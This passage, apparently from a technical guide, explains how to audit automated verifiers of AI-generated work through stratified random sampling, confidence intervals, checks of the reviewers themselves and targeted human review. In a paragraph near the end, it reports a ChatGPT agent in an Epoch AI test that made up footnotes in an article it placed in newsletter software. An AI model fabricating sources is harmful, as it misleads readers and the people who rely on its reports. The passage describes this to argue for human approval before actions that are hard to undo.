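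Scientific journals have a similar problem. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind published economics articles, using the data and code packages that came with them. Across 4,452 packages from five journals, the model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Many of these may be trivial, and some may be the model's own mistakes, so the count doesn't mean that most of the articles reach wrong conclusions. But it suggests that a machine can find many inconsistencies that human reviewers miss, since few referees have time to recompute every number.

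Sometimes the human answer is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Several of the model's answers were at first marked wrong but turned out to be right, and the errors were in the human solutions. Human labels are still good evidence about a verifier's accuracy, but when the two disagree, somebody has to investigate rather than assume that the person is right.

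### Measuring a verifier with a small audit

A developer can find out how often a verifier is wrong without reading the whole dataset. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 attempts are correct. The verifier accepts 410 attempts, including 140 wrong ones, and rejects 590, including 30 correct ones. The developer knows how many attempts the verifier accepted and rejected, but not how many of those verdicts were mistakes.

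The developer draws 100 accepted and 100 rejected attempts at random and mixes them. Reviewers then judge each attempt without knowing whether the verifier accepted it. In a typical result, they find 34 wrong attempts among the accepted ones and 5 correct attempts among the rejected ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the pool | 410 | 590 |
| Attempts reviewed | 100 | 100 |
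| Mistaken verdicts found | 34 | 5 |
| Plausible share of mistaken verdicts | 25% to 44% | 2% to 11% |
| Estimated mistakes in the pool | 139 | 30 |

The estimates in the last row come from applying each sample's share of mistakes to the part of the pool it was drawn from. Of the accepted attempts, an estimated 139 are wrong and 271 are correct. Of the rejected attempts, an estimated 30 are correct and 560 are wrong. The verifier therefore accepted about 271 of 301 correct attempts, for an estimated TPR of 90%, and about 139 of 699 wrong ones, for an estimated FPR of 20%. Reviewers had to read only 200 attempts to estimate both rates.

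Calculating the rates directly from the 200 reviewed attempts, without scaling up to the full pool, would overstate both, giving a TPR of 93% and an FPR of 26%. This is because accepted attempts make up half of the sample but only 41% of the pool.

An audit of accepted attempts alone would show that about a third of the dataset is wrong, but it would give neither of the verifier's error rates. It would also miss every good attempt that the verifier rejected. In Terminal-World, LLM judges rated about two thirds of the failed trajectories as having completed their tasks, so most of the verifier's mistakes there may have been rejections of good attempts.

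Sampling accepted and rejected attempts separately also helps when a verifier accepts few attempts. If it accepted 5%, a random sample of 200 from the whole pool would include about 10 accepted attempts, too few to estimate how clean the dataset is.

The plausible ranges in the table are 95% intervals. For a share p in a sample of n attempts, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the two ends as

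(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Combining the unfavourable ends of both ranges gives a TPR between about 78% and 96%, and an FPR between 15% and 25%. These ranges are a little wider than they need to be, but they show that 200 reviews can distinguish a good verifier from a poor one and can't settle a difference of two or three points.

Most of the uncertainty about the TPR comes from the rejected attempts. Each correct attempt that reviewers find among them represents about six in the pool, so finding two more or two fewer would noticeably change the estimate. If reviewers read 300 rejected attempts and found 15 correct ones, the range for the share of rejected attempts that are correct would narrow from 2–11% to 3–8%. To improve the FPR estimate, reviewers would need to read more accepted attempts instead.

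### How much a clean sample proves

If reviewers find no errors in 100 accepted attempts, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or nearly 5%. More generally, if n reviews find no errors, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on the error rate p of roughly 3/n. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a developer therefore needs about 300 reviews that find no errors, and for 0.1% about 3,000.

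Zhu and Kang, for example, cleaned an answer key by adding rules to their checker until a random sample of 100 contained no mistakes. The 3% limit would still allow about 380 mistakes in the dataset of 12,769 problems. That limit is slightly optimistic because they kept drawing samples until one was clean, so a lucky sample could have ended the process too early.

In METR's study, the maintainers read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. METR takes this as support for its assumption that the tests rarely reject good work, but the evidence is fairly weak because one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 18%.

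The intervals also assume that the reviewed attempts are independent. SKT collected up to eight trajectories per task, and a faulty evaluator can spoil all of a task's trajectories, so 100 trajectories from 15 tasks provide much less information about the pipeline than 100 trajectories from 100 tasks. Verifiers can also err more on hard tasks, so a developer who needs to know how clean the hard part of a dataset is should sample it separately.

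Reviewers' mistakes matter most when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose they mistake one wrong attempt in 20 for a correct one. Among the 100 rejected attempts, they would report about 10 correct ones instead of 5, and the estimated TPR would fall from 90% to 83%, though the verifier hadn't changed. The estimated FPR would hardly move.

OpenAI guarded against such mistakes by having an additional team check every fault that a reviewer reported. In an audit, a second person can examine the cases where the first reviewer and the verifier disagree. They should also examine some where the two agree, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the verifier's measured accuracy but cannot lower it.

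Once developers use an audit's findings to improve the verifier, the audited sample no longer gives a fair estimate of the verifier's error rates, and they need a new sample.

### Which cases to send to people

Reviewing random samples is the right way to measure a verifier but an inefficient way to find individual faults. In the example, people reading rejected attempts would spend most of their time confirming that the attempts are wrong. Developers who have reviewing time left after the audit can use automated results to choose what people read.

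Reviewers should usually check tasks and tests before trajectories, because one faulty evaluator affects every example made from its task. They should look early at tasks that a strong model fails every time, as OpenAI's audit showed. They should also look early at tasks where only a few of many attempts pass, because Rao and colleagues' experts found the largest share of wrong solutions there.

Disagreements between different kinds of verifiers are another good source of cases for human review. If a program accepts a patch but a model that reads the trajectory rejects it, one of them is wrong.

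Automated checks can't reliably answer some questions, such as whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem or whether a conclusion follows from an experiment, so people have to judge them. Reviewers need the code, the logs and the number of attempts as well as the finished paper, and they should be able to rerun at least part of the work. Examining the finished product more closely may not reveal a problem, just as watching the video more carefully wouldn't have let Luu expose the staged bug.

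Reviewing finished work is too late to prevent mistakes that are hard to undo. In one of Epoch AI's tests, a ChatGPT agent copied an article into the group's newsletter software and made up the footnotes. Its cursor then hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers, but it didn't press the button, and the researcher was able to step in. Before an action that would be hard to undo, a harness should pause and ask a person for approval.

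Cases a developer picks because they look suspicious aren't representative of the whole dataset. If 30 of 50 disputed patches turn out to be wrong, that doesn't mean 60% of the accepted data is wrong. The results of targeted reviews therefore belong in a separate record from those of the random audit.

People can also stop reviewing a kind of work once the evidence is good enough. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and its staff now partly automate that step. Some charts are still bad, but a person can usually spot one at a glance, whereas a subtle error in a data analysis could take hours to find.
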